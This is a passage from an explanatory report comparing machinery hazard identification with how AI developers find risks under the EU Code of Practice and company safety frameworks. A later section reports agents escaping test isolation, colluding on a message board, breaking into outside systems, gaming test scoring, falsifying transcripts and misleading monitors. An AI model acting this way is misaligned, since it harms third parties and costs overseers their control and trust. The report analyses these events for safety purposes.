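The estimate doesn't distinguish between one unseen type with a probability of 2 per cent and ten thousand very rare ones, and it doesn't measure their severity. It also depends on how finely the developer sorts the cases. If the developer uses only the 24 MIT subdomains, each will probably contain several cases, so n₁ and the estimate will both be zero. That can happen because the categories are broad, even if the developer hasn't found every misuse.

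### When the source of cases changes

The estimate assumes that each new case comes independently from the same source as the old ones. Ecologists can often assume this when sampling insects from a forest, because rare species don't change their behavior to avoid being counted.

Software testing provides some evidence about what happens when this assumption doesn't hold. A fuzzer is a program that tests other software by feeding it many generated inputs. Some fuzzers learn as they go, using inputs that reached new parts of the software to create the next ones. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied estimates from ecology to a fuzzer of this kind, running it on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates performed reasonably well despite the learning.

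Böhme was less optimistic three years later. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates systematically and substantially understate the risk for fuzzers that learn, because such a fuzzer improves as it runs and so becomes more likely to find a particular error. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk is acceptable may need to run the test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk falls to that level. The paper proposes new estimators that correct for this.

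Fraudsters who study a chatbot's filters learn in a similar way. Suppose a gang discovers that it can get past them by writing its requests as spreadsheet formulas. The developer has never seen this trick, so the estimate of 2 per cent for all unseen types included it. The gang shares it, and 300 of the next 2,000 cases, or 15 per cent, are of this one type. The calculation was right for the old source of cases, but the source has changed. The new estimators may not help much, because they were designed with knowledge of how the fuzzer chose its next input, and a developer doesn't know how the gang chooses its next trick.

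A new model has the same effect without any attacker. Even if people send the same requests, the new model may answer some that the old one couldn't, and once users notice what it can do, they will ask for other things. The developer then has to start a new count, so on the first day after release, when it knows least about the new model, N is zero and it has no estimate.

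## How AI developers identify hazards now

Developers of the most capable AI models have had a written procedure for finding risks since July 2025, when independent experts completed a Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign can show they meet their legal duties by following the Code, and others have to show this in some other way. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which deals with systemic risk, and Meta is not on the list.

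### Choosing the systemic risks

In that chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to begin with a list of candidate risks of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Developers must also draw on a list of examples that is much broader than anything in machinery safety. The examples include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, concentration of power and non-human welfare.

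When developers compile the list, they must consider incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office, which supervises them. They also gather information that isn't specific to one model, through methods such as literature reviews, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with lay people. The interviews serve a similar purpose to including a machine operator in the team, as ISO advises.

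The next step is to analyse the nature and sources of each candidate. The Code lists 37 possible sources: 14 capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws; 10 tendencies, such as making things up; and 13 other factors, such as access to tools or the number of users. These sources are close to what ISO 12100 calls hazards. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, the European Commission picks out the entries on autonomy, long-term planning, access to tools, human oversight and interaction with other AI systems.

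The developer then decides which candidate risks are systemic. Under the Code, a systemic risk has three essential characteristics. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale through products built on the model. Six other characteristics, including speed and irreversibility, count in favour of selecting a risk.

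Three candidates show how this selection might work.

| Candidate | Type | Possible sources | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tells people with chest pain that they probably have indigestion | Public health | False answers, many users, use for a task the model isn't suited to | Dropped on a strict reading, because weaker models make the same mistake |
| Lonely people withdraw from their friends after months with an AI companion | Public health | Ability to persuade, many users | Unclear, because the harm grows with the number of users but older models can cause it too |
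| A gang makes ten thousand fraudulent phone calls at once in cloned voices | Public security | Speech, autonomy, ability to work at scale | Selected if only the most advanced models can keep up such conversations |

A developer can therefore search widely for risks and still keep very few. Samwald and colleagues tell readers to resolve doubts about these lists in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm, which is a reason not to drop a serious risk on a technicality. But they also call the link to high-impact capabilities essential, and the chest-pain case doesn't clearly have that link.

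Four risks stay on every developer's list, whatever the analysis finds:

- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Fixing these four in advance prevents a developer from arguing that the most alarming ones do not belong on its list, but it also lets the developer fill most of that list without searching for hazards.

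### Writing risk scenarios

The Code instructs developers, in a single sentence, to write risk scenarios for each risk on the list, with a number and level of detail that are "appropriate". For cyberattacks, one scenario might be that two criminals with modest programming skills use the model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's booking software, lock the patient records and demand a ransom.

These scenarios affect how thoroughly the developer has to test. Samwald and colleagues require testers to be at least as good at getting dangerous work out of a model as the people misusing it in the scenario. Testers can therefore stop much sooner if the scenario involves two amateurs than if it involves a professional gang.

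A developer can also do without outside evaluators for a risk if its new model counts as "similarly safe" to an older one. One condition is that the developer foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. A company that writes only a few vague scenarios therefore makes its later work easier, and the AI Office is responsible for catching this.

Some hazards come to light only in testing. The Code requires open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, but it places them in the analysis of risks the developer has already identified. Suppose testers studying cyberattacks notice that the model encourages users' delusions. The developer should take this into account the next time it compiles its candidates, since the Code tells it to use relevant information about the model. A saw maker's team would add a newly noticed hazard to the form, but the Code's instructions for testing don't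 tell testers to report a hazard that belongs to another risk, or to one that isn't on the list.

### What developers have to foresee

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" appears in the Code several times, but never before the word "misuse". Developers should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software others may build around the model and the computing power it may have. They have to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. They also estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that reaches a higher risk level. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which the Code reproduces, refers to reasonably foreseeable negative effects.

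In machinery safety, designers have to foresee what people will do. A developer following the Code has to foresee that an integrator may connect its model to a payment system. The Code doesn't specifically require the developer to consider whether a tired clerk will approve every payment the agent proposes. The closest of the 37 sources is the last, "inappropriate use of the model", such as using it for applications that don't match its capabilities. Developers must also describe how they expect people to use the model and explain their assumptions. But the Code gives them no equivalent of ISO's list of tasks or its seven kinds of behaviour to check those assumptions against.

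Where the Code discusses misuse, it deals mostly with malicious actors, and much of what they do would count as abuse in the CEN-CENELEC paper's terms. It covers attackers in detail but has little on carelessness. The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 has nearly the opposite gap, because it covers carelessness in detail but excludes illegal misuse.

The structure of the AI Act explains part of this gap. Article 9 will require providers of high-risk systems to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, while the Code only has to cover systemic risks. If a general chatbot isn't a high-risk system and a particular misuse of it isn't a systemic risk, the Act doesn't require anyone to look for that misuse. This is probably true for the man who mistakes his chest pain for indigestion, although people like him are among the easiest users to predict.

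### What three companies track

Many developers also publish their own frameworks for severe risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The frameworks differ more than one might expect from the Code's fixed list.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets four thresholds. The first covers AI systems that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The second covers systems that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers systems that could carry out sabotage in a high-stakes setting, such as an AI company's own research. The fourth covers systems that could automate research, starting with research on AI.

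OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, with three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU, and uses the same four categories as the Code.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* groups its categories under misuse and under machine learning research and misalignment. "Misalignment" means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

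| Risk | Code of Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Fixed risk | Two thresholds | Both documents | Misuse category |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Fixed risk, under the same heading | No threshold | Governance document, and as a research topic in the other | Misuse category, under the same heading |
| Cyberattacks | Fixed risk | No threshold | Both documents | Misuse category |
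| Harmful manipulation | Fixed risk | No threshold | Governance document only | Misuse category |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Fixed risk | Threshold for high-stakes settings | Governance document, and partly as a research topic in the other | Own category |
| Automated AI research | Possible cause of loss of control | Own threshold | Both documents | Own category |

A company may address a risk even where the table shows a gap. Anthropic, for example, has no threshold for cyberattacks, but it has signed the Code, which requires it to assess them. According to the company's policy, separate documents cover legal requirements that go further, and its usage policy and research on social effects deal with other concerns.

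The companies also set different severity thresholds. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's governance document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. A ransomware attack that cost hospitals $2 billion would meet OpenAI's threshold but might not meet Anthropic's. If sixty people each died after a chatbot misjudged their chest pain, the deaths would not obviously meet either threshold, because each would be a separate incident.

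### How a category enters or leaves

OpenAI has published criteria for adding a capability to its own list. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the capability must pose a danger that is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Capabilities that don't yet qualify can become research categories. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists several categories that the company added that April, including a model's ability to hide what it can do, get round safeguards, copy itself or prevent a shutdown.

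These criteria are useful for deciding what to test, but a saw maker who used them to identify hazards would leave out the blade because it isn't novel. They would leave out noise for the same reason, and because it takes years to damage someone's hearing. ISO lists both as hazards and assesses their severity and probability afterwards. Requiring a danger to be measurable can also exclude a new hazard when it most needs investigating, because the developer may not yet understand it well enough to measure it.

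OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the same 2025 update, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework*, 2025). OpenAI restored manipulation to its published categories in its governance document of May 2026. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory, has set no levels for it, and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

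The return probably comes more from the Code than from a new search for hazards. OpenAI wrote the document to meet legal requirements, and its descriptions of cyberattacks and weapons repeat the Code's wording almost exactly. GovAI points out that the companies' frameworks also served as a foundation for regulation, including the EU's. Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. Agreement among these lists is therefore weaker evidence that they are complete than it would be if separate teams had worked independently.

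Anthropic's list has changed several times. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes in March 2025 and split its threshold for AI research in two. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons that May. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company.

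In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger some assessment and mitigation before a risk reaches a critical level. This helps the company act earlier on risks in its existing categories, but doesn't help it find new categories.

The Code's four fixed risks are harder to change than a company's own categories. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text. A developer that finds a fifth risk can add it to its own assessment straight away, but its competitors don't have to do the same.

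### How much of the search is public

All three companies say that they identify hazards, but they publish much more about the results than about the process. OpenAI refers to "a variety of structured processes" and a holistic assessment that draws on its own research, academics, industry groups and governments. OpenAI doesn't explain in the document which candidate hazards it considered, which it rejected or why. A reader can't tell, for example, whether it considered emotional dependence on chatbots and decided that it wasn't severe enough, or never considered it.

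In announcing the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its assessments include "systematic risk identification". The framework now has a section on this step, but it is less than a page long, with little room for a record of a search for risks.

Anthropic makes a more specific commitment. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report must include the company's criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. Outsiders can dispute those criteria, but it is harder for them to check how the company applied them, because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to list the risks it considered and left out.

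Under the Code, developers send the AI Office a report on each model that describes how they identified risks and what they assumed about the model's use. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed scenario for a biological attack could help an attacker. That reason is much weaker for a list of candidate risks that developers rejected, many of which would be things like bad medical advice.

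Outside assessors have also found hazard identification weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered the identification, analysis, treatment and governance of risk. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52 per cent. SaferAI found that almost no company looked systematically for unknown risks.

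Those scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer that searches thoroughly but publishes little would do badly. The scores also predate the current versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Still, a company with a thorough method for finding unknown risks would have little reason to hide that it had one.

### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

American developers also have voluntary guidance from NIST, which issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. "Dual-use" means that a model has legitimate uses but could also help someone do serious harm. NIST asks developers to anticipate misuse, including by describing who might misuse a model and how, before they measure what the model can do.

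NIST's guidance requires more of a search than a list of categories does, because developers have to describe the people who might misuse a model and the methods they would use. A team might start with a disgruntled laboratory technician, ask what she could already do without the model, and then look for the step where she would get stuck. But the guidance addresses deliberate misuse that threatens public safety, so it leaves out most of the ordinary mistakes that machine designers look for. The AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that wrote the guidance, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

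### The case for a short list

Companies have good reasons to concentrate on a few categories. In the first version of its framework, from 2023, OpenAI said it kept the number small so that it could "go deep". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* gives a similar reason for the 2025 version, which is to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most. Testing whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen takes biologists, secure facilities and months of preparation. A company that spread the same people over fifty risks might learn very little about any of them.

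The Code requires a developer to have scenarios, suitable tests and qualified testers for each systemic risk, so the work grows with the number of risks. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. If one team evaluated the 24 subdomains of the MIT risk repository one after another at that rate, it would need 480 working days, or about two years, and the developer would have replaced the model by then.

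Developers also have good reason to address the most severe hazards first. A developer can correct a chatbot's bad recipe advice after the first complaints, but could not reverse a pandemic. Outsiders can also see when a company has crossed a measurable threshold much more easily than they can tell whether it has kept a promise to consider all possible harms.

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, made the opposite case in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the Code's first draft. It warned that effort spent on the draft's categories could leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. It also objected to handling those risks only at the level of the model, without regard to context. The final Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to consider five broad types of risk as well as the fixed four. It doesn't settle how much effort developers should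 put into the broad search, and a company with a deadline will probably spend most of its time on the four risks it can't avoid.

### Borrowing a list without the search behind it

The arguments for a short list concern where to spend money on testing, and a developer can accept them and still search widely. A saw maker can write down 105 pairs of tasks and behaviours in an afternoon, cross out most of them and spend the next six months on the guard. A developer could likewise record several hundred candidates, give a reason for setting most of them aside and then test four in depth. A developer that starts from a fixed list of categories adopts the results of someone's earlier search and selection without repeating the search.

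Machine makers also rely on an existing list of hazards when they use a type C standard, but that list draws on a long record of accidents with similar machines. The four risks in the Code have a much shorter history, and the models keep gaining abilities.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that tests AI models, begins with capability thresholds, the levels at which an ability would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. A threshold is useful only if someone has already identified which ability to worry about. To address this, OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included a separate stream of work on "unknown unknowns". The Code gives every signatory a similar task by calling for a broad search, which can draw partly on data from real-world use. In July 2026, the AI Office met with signatories and discussed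 how developers might use such data, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

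## What incidents and usage records add

A team that relies only on imagination to find hazards will miss some of what people actually do, so machine designers also consult records of accidents and everyday use.

### Accident history as an input

In its 2025 draft, ISO asks designers to collect the history of accidents, incidents and malfunctions of the machine or similar ones. They should also look for health damage that develops slowly, such as hearing loss, and talk to potential users where practicable. ISO calls an incident that harmed someone an accident and one that didn't a near miss. If a saw throws a board at the wall, that is a near miss, but it would have been an accident if a joiner had been standing one step to the left. A workshop that records only injuries therefore loses much of what it could learn about kickback.

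The warnings about wrong uses that the Machinery Regulation requires depend on the same history of incidents and use. The maker of a new kind of machine has to take that history from similar machines.

Under ISO's rule, an absence of accidents does not show that the risk is low. One reason is that if a thousand saws run for a year without an amputation, the true rate could still be about three per thousand saws a year. This estimate uses the statistical rule of three, which says that after n trials without an event, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is roughly 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. If the maker then sells 200,000 saws, there could be 600 amputations a year.

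A safeguard may also explain the lack of accidents. ISO notes that accident data can help establish the risk of a type of machine fitted with a particular type of protective measure. A maker who removes a guard because nobody has been hurt can no longer rely on those data.

### Studies of ordinary use

A developer that runs its own model can record how people use it, which a saw maker cannot do. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues from OpenAI and several universities analysed about 1.1 million conversations, using software to classify the messages so that no researcher had to read them. About 10 per cent of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, and nearly 6 per cent concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week at the time, so roughly a billion a week fell into the health group. A developer could hardly call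 it unusual for someone to ask a chatbot about chest pain.

The study doesn't show whether he then called a doctor. It also left out banned accounts and people who said they were under 18. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but they remove many of the fraudsters and children whom a search for misuse should include.

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses the company's Claude models to summarise conversations, group similar ones and describe each group. It can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results, although the individual requests looked harmless. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations. This can hide rare misuses, which are the hardest to think of in advance.

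Usage data can also show where people are less likely to catch a mistake. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that businesses handed the model tasks to complete in 77 per cent of their use of its programming interface, compared with about half of conversations in its own app.

Some searches of usage records look for one kind of conversation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A reviewer who read a few hundred random conversations could easily find none of these.

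### Misuse that somebody noticed

OpenAI and Anthropic also report on malicious users they have banned. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that the attackers were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. A month later, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The group told Claude that the work was defensive security testing.

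AI companies' reports of misuse are useful for writing risk scenarios because they describe who the attackers were, what they wanted and which steps they gave to the model. They are a poor guide to how common the misuse is, because a company that doubles its investigations team may report twice as many cases without any change in what users do.

Public incident databases cover more companies and more kinds of harm. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, which its editors group by incident, while the OECD's monitor finds incidents in the news automatically. Both over-represent harms that a victim notices and a journalist finds interesting. A chatbot that gives ten thousand people slightly wrong tax advice may never appear. Researchers also can't calculate an accident rate from these databases, because nobody knows how many times people used each product safely.

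### Monitoring and reporting under the Code

The EU's Code of Practice makes some of this record-keeping a duty for developers. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to monitor a model from its release until they withdraw it. They suggest methods such as collecting user feedback, providing anonymous reporting channels, rewarding people who find faults, and watching public forums and known malicious software. A developer may also have to update its report on its own model after a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model.

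When a model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to a serious incident, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time of learning about it.

| What happened | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
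| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. Samwald and colleagues want companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because relevant information may otherwise be lost or overwritten.

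These deadlines don't apply to near misses. A developer must include data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident, but one that leads to nothing may remain inside the company. The monitoring duty also begins only at release, although developers must track serious incidents throughout a model's life. Two of the most informative sets of incidents in 2026 involved tests and internal use.

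### Faster attacks on familiar weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and gained no abilities that a typical attacker lacks. The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), also says that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want.

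These attacks were foreseeable in any ordinary sense of the word. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, had warned of major changes within months. A developer that already listed cyberattacks as a misuse would have had no new hazard to add in November, but good reason to raise its estimate of how often they happen.

The evidence arrived late, though. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that no rise in attacks had yet matched the surge in software fixes. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still hadn't seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The measures aren't identical, but it would have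 been wrong to take the apparently quiet autumn as a sign of low risk.

Assuming that future attacks will be just as unoriginal would be equally risky. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December after its November report, the NCSC warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

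In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them with reduced safeguards on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the isolation, exchanged messages through an internal server, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had also misunderstood the scoring, so the attack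 did not improve their results.

OpenAI had several near misses to learn from before the attack on Hugging Face. An agent left the first message on a message board on 12 May, during training, and by late May an internal team had noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board, and resumed testing. The leaders handling the failure didn't know about the board. The attack began within days.

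A workshop would make a similar mistake if it kept clearing away thrown boards without asking why the saw threw them. Several people at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem, but nobody had combined their observations. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. ISO has this use of "similar machinery" in mind, in which one company's accident prompts another to examine its own product.

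The review was incomplete because Anthropic's first search had missed some of the records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed in September. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, Claude was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and Claude went on to attack real systems.

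In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left a connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

The October disclosures concerned milder behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).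 Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Misuse, malfunction or neither

These incidents hardly fit ISO's definition of misuse, because no user misused the models. But people made mistakes by leaving a connection open and letting a test continue after an alert. Designers should foresee such mistakes, since testing is one of the tasks on ISO's list. The mistakes explain how the models could reach outside systems, but not why the models attacked them.

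ISO defines a malfunction as the failure of a machine to perform an intended function. Whether the agents malfunctioned depends on how one describes their function. They were trying very hard to perform it if it was just to solve the task, but they failed if it was to do so without touching anyone else's systems. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, the instructions didn't state which systems were in scope.

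The models acquired these tendencies before the tests began, so "unintended self-evolving behaviour", one of the causes of malfunction on ISO's list, would be a weak explanation. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the earlier cheating and may have made the later behaviour more likely.

The car standard ISO 21448 is a closer match because it applies even when nothing has broken. But a car camera blinded by low sun is still different from a system working around its maker's restrictions, so harm from a system's own action needs its own heading in a hazard search. ISO's basic vocabulary can describe this harm without either label. The hazard is a model that can break into computers and tends to do so without permission, the hazardous situation is its access to other people's systems, and the hazardous event is the break-in.

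How a company classifies an incident affects what it fixes. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they would risk harm to finish a task and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A company that recorded the incident as a configuration mistake would have closed the connection and left the model's behaviour unchanged.

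### Whether anyone had named the hazard

Developers and regulators had described this kind of harm before July. Anthropic (2025) published a report in October 2025 on harm caused largely by a model's own actions, excluding cases where harmful human intent plays a central role. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) summarised the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible" and added that the company's safety policy had so far come into force mainly to address human misuse.

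In April 2026, another Anthropic risk report considered the threat of a model using its access inside an organisation to exploit or tamper with that organisation's systems. OpenAI's agents did roughly this to OpenAI three months later. The threat as worded did not cover actions against an outside company such as Hugging Face.

The Code of Practice also came close. In it, Samwald and colleagues list loss of control as a fixed risk and name "colluding" with other AI systems, evading human oversight and weak infrastructure security as possible sources of risk. According to The Decoder, METR had also documented dozens of actual incidents across the major AI companies.

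The hazard was therefore on several lists, but listing it didn't lead companies to identify the situations in which it would cause harm. Anthropic did not regard its incidents as "categorically new failure modes", and had reported milder forms of the same behaviour when releasing earlier models. Yet it had not anticipated the incidents in its tests before release. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. A saw maker would make a similar mistake by listing the blade as a hazard without considering what happens when someone changes it.

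### What the records leave out

Developers can count only the misuse they detect, and a careful attacker's usage looks like an ordinary customer's. Keeping more complete records for longer would help, but those records contain people's medical concerns and their employers' confidential information. Privacy rules and contracts with business customers limit what a developer may keep or read.

Unlike machinery, AI systems can also mislead the people and programs that check on them. Anthropic tested new monitors for reckless behaviour and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. It also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, because there was too much material for people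 to read.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see most later use of the model. This matters for the attacks the NCSC described, which relied on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to other models. If attackers move to open models because companies ban their accounts, a developer's reports will show less misuse while the total stays the same or grows. Victims can report an attack, but they often can't tell which model the attacker used.

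Finally, developers often replace a model within months, before anyone has gathered much experience with it, though some of that experience applies to later models. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Testers could use the older model's record to decide what behaviour to look for in the newer ones, but it was a poor guide to how often that behaviour would occur.

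## Estimating the risk of each misuse

After listing a misuse, designers estimate how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. In its 2025 draft, ISO splits the probability into three parts: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a joiner working close to a saw blade, the designer estimates how badly the blade could cut him, how often his hand is near it, how likely his hand is to slip, and whether he could pull his hand back in time.

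### Choosing a severity

Severity is hard to choose because almost any injury could kill someone, even a small cut if it turns septic. In its guide to methods, ISO suggests estimating the risk for several severities and keeping the highest result. The guide includes a risk matrix, a table that gives a risk level for each combination of severity class and probability class. Here are the matrix's ratings for three outcomes of touching a saw blade, using invented probabilities.

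| Outcome | Severity | Probability | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nick that needs a plaster | Minor | Very likely | Medium |
| A lost finger and months off work | Serious | Likely | High |
| Death from an infected cut | Catastrophic | Remote | Low |

Losing a finger gives the highest risk, although it is neither the worst outcome nor the most common. A designer who looked only at the worst outcome would rate this risk as low, and one who looked only at the most common outcome would rate it as medium.

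The classes in this matrix are loosely defined, and "likely" means only that the harm "can occur". ISO accepts qualitative estimates like this for many machines, and it warns that scoring systems can give a false impression of accuracy, since someone still has to choose the scores.

### The bench saw on a risk graph

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, contains a widely used decision tree called a risk graph. Designers use it to work out how reliable each safety function has to be. For a sensor that stops the saw blade when a hand comes near, the designer imagines the saw without the sensor and answers three questions.

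| Question | A hand slips while feeding a board | The blade starts while someone is changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the injury slight (S1) or serious (S2)? | S2 | S2 |
| Is exposure rare or short (F1), or frequent or long (F2)? | F2, because the joiner feeds boards all day | F1, because changing a blade takes a few minutes a week |
| Can the person avoid the harm (P1) or hardly ever (P2)? | P2 | P2 |
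| Required performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest) | e | d |

The average chance of a dangerous failure per hour must be below one in ten million at level e and below one in a million at level d. Changing the answer about exposure or avoidance moves the result by one level, and changing the one about severity moves it by two.

The guide to methods has a different risk graph, which also takes into account how likely the hazardous event is. ISO rates the probability as medium if a trained worker with more than six months' experience might make the mistake, and as high if only an untrained beginner would. Avoidance counts as possible only under certain conditions, such as when the parts move at less than 0.25 metres per second, about 1/200 of the speed of a typical bench saw's teeth, and the worker knows the danger and can react.

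This graph works poorly for slow harm such as hearing loss, because each joiner's total noise dose depends on the hours spent beside the saw, which only the workshop knows. The developer of an AI companion has a similar problem. It can count the hours a user spends talking to the companion but doesn't know how much time they spend with friends.

### Four factors for a criminal misuse

The risk graph assumes that the designer can picture who is near the hazard. When a gang uses a chatbot for fraud, the victims may never have used the chatbot at all. A simple alternative is to count how often the misuse succeeds in a year:

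successful misuses = users × share who attempt it × share of those who get past the safeguards × share of those who succeed

Suppose a model has a billion users, and the three shares are one in a million, one in a hundred and one in ten:

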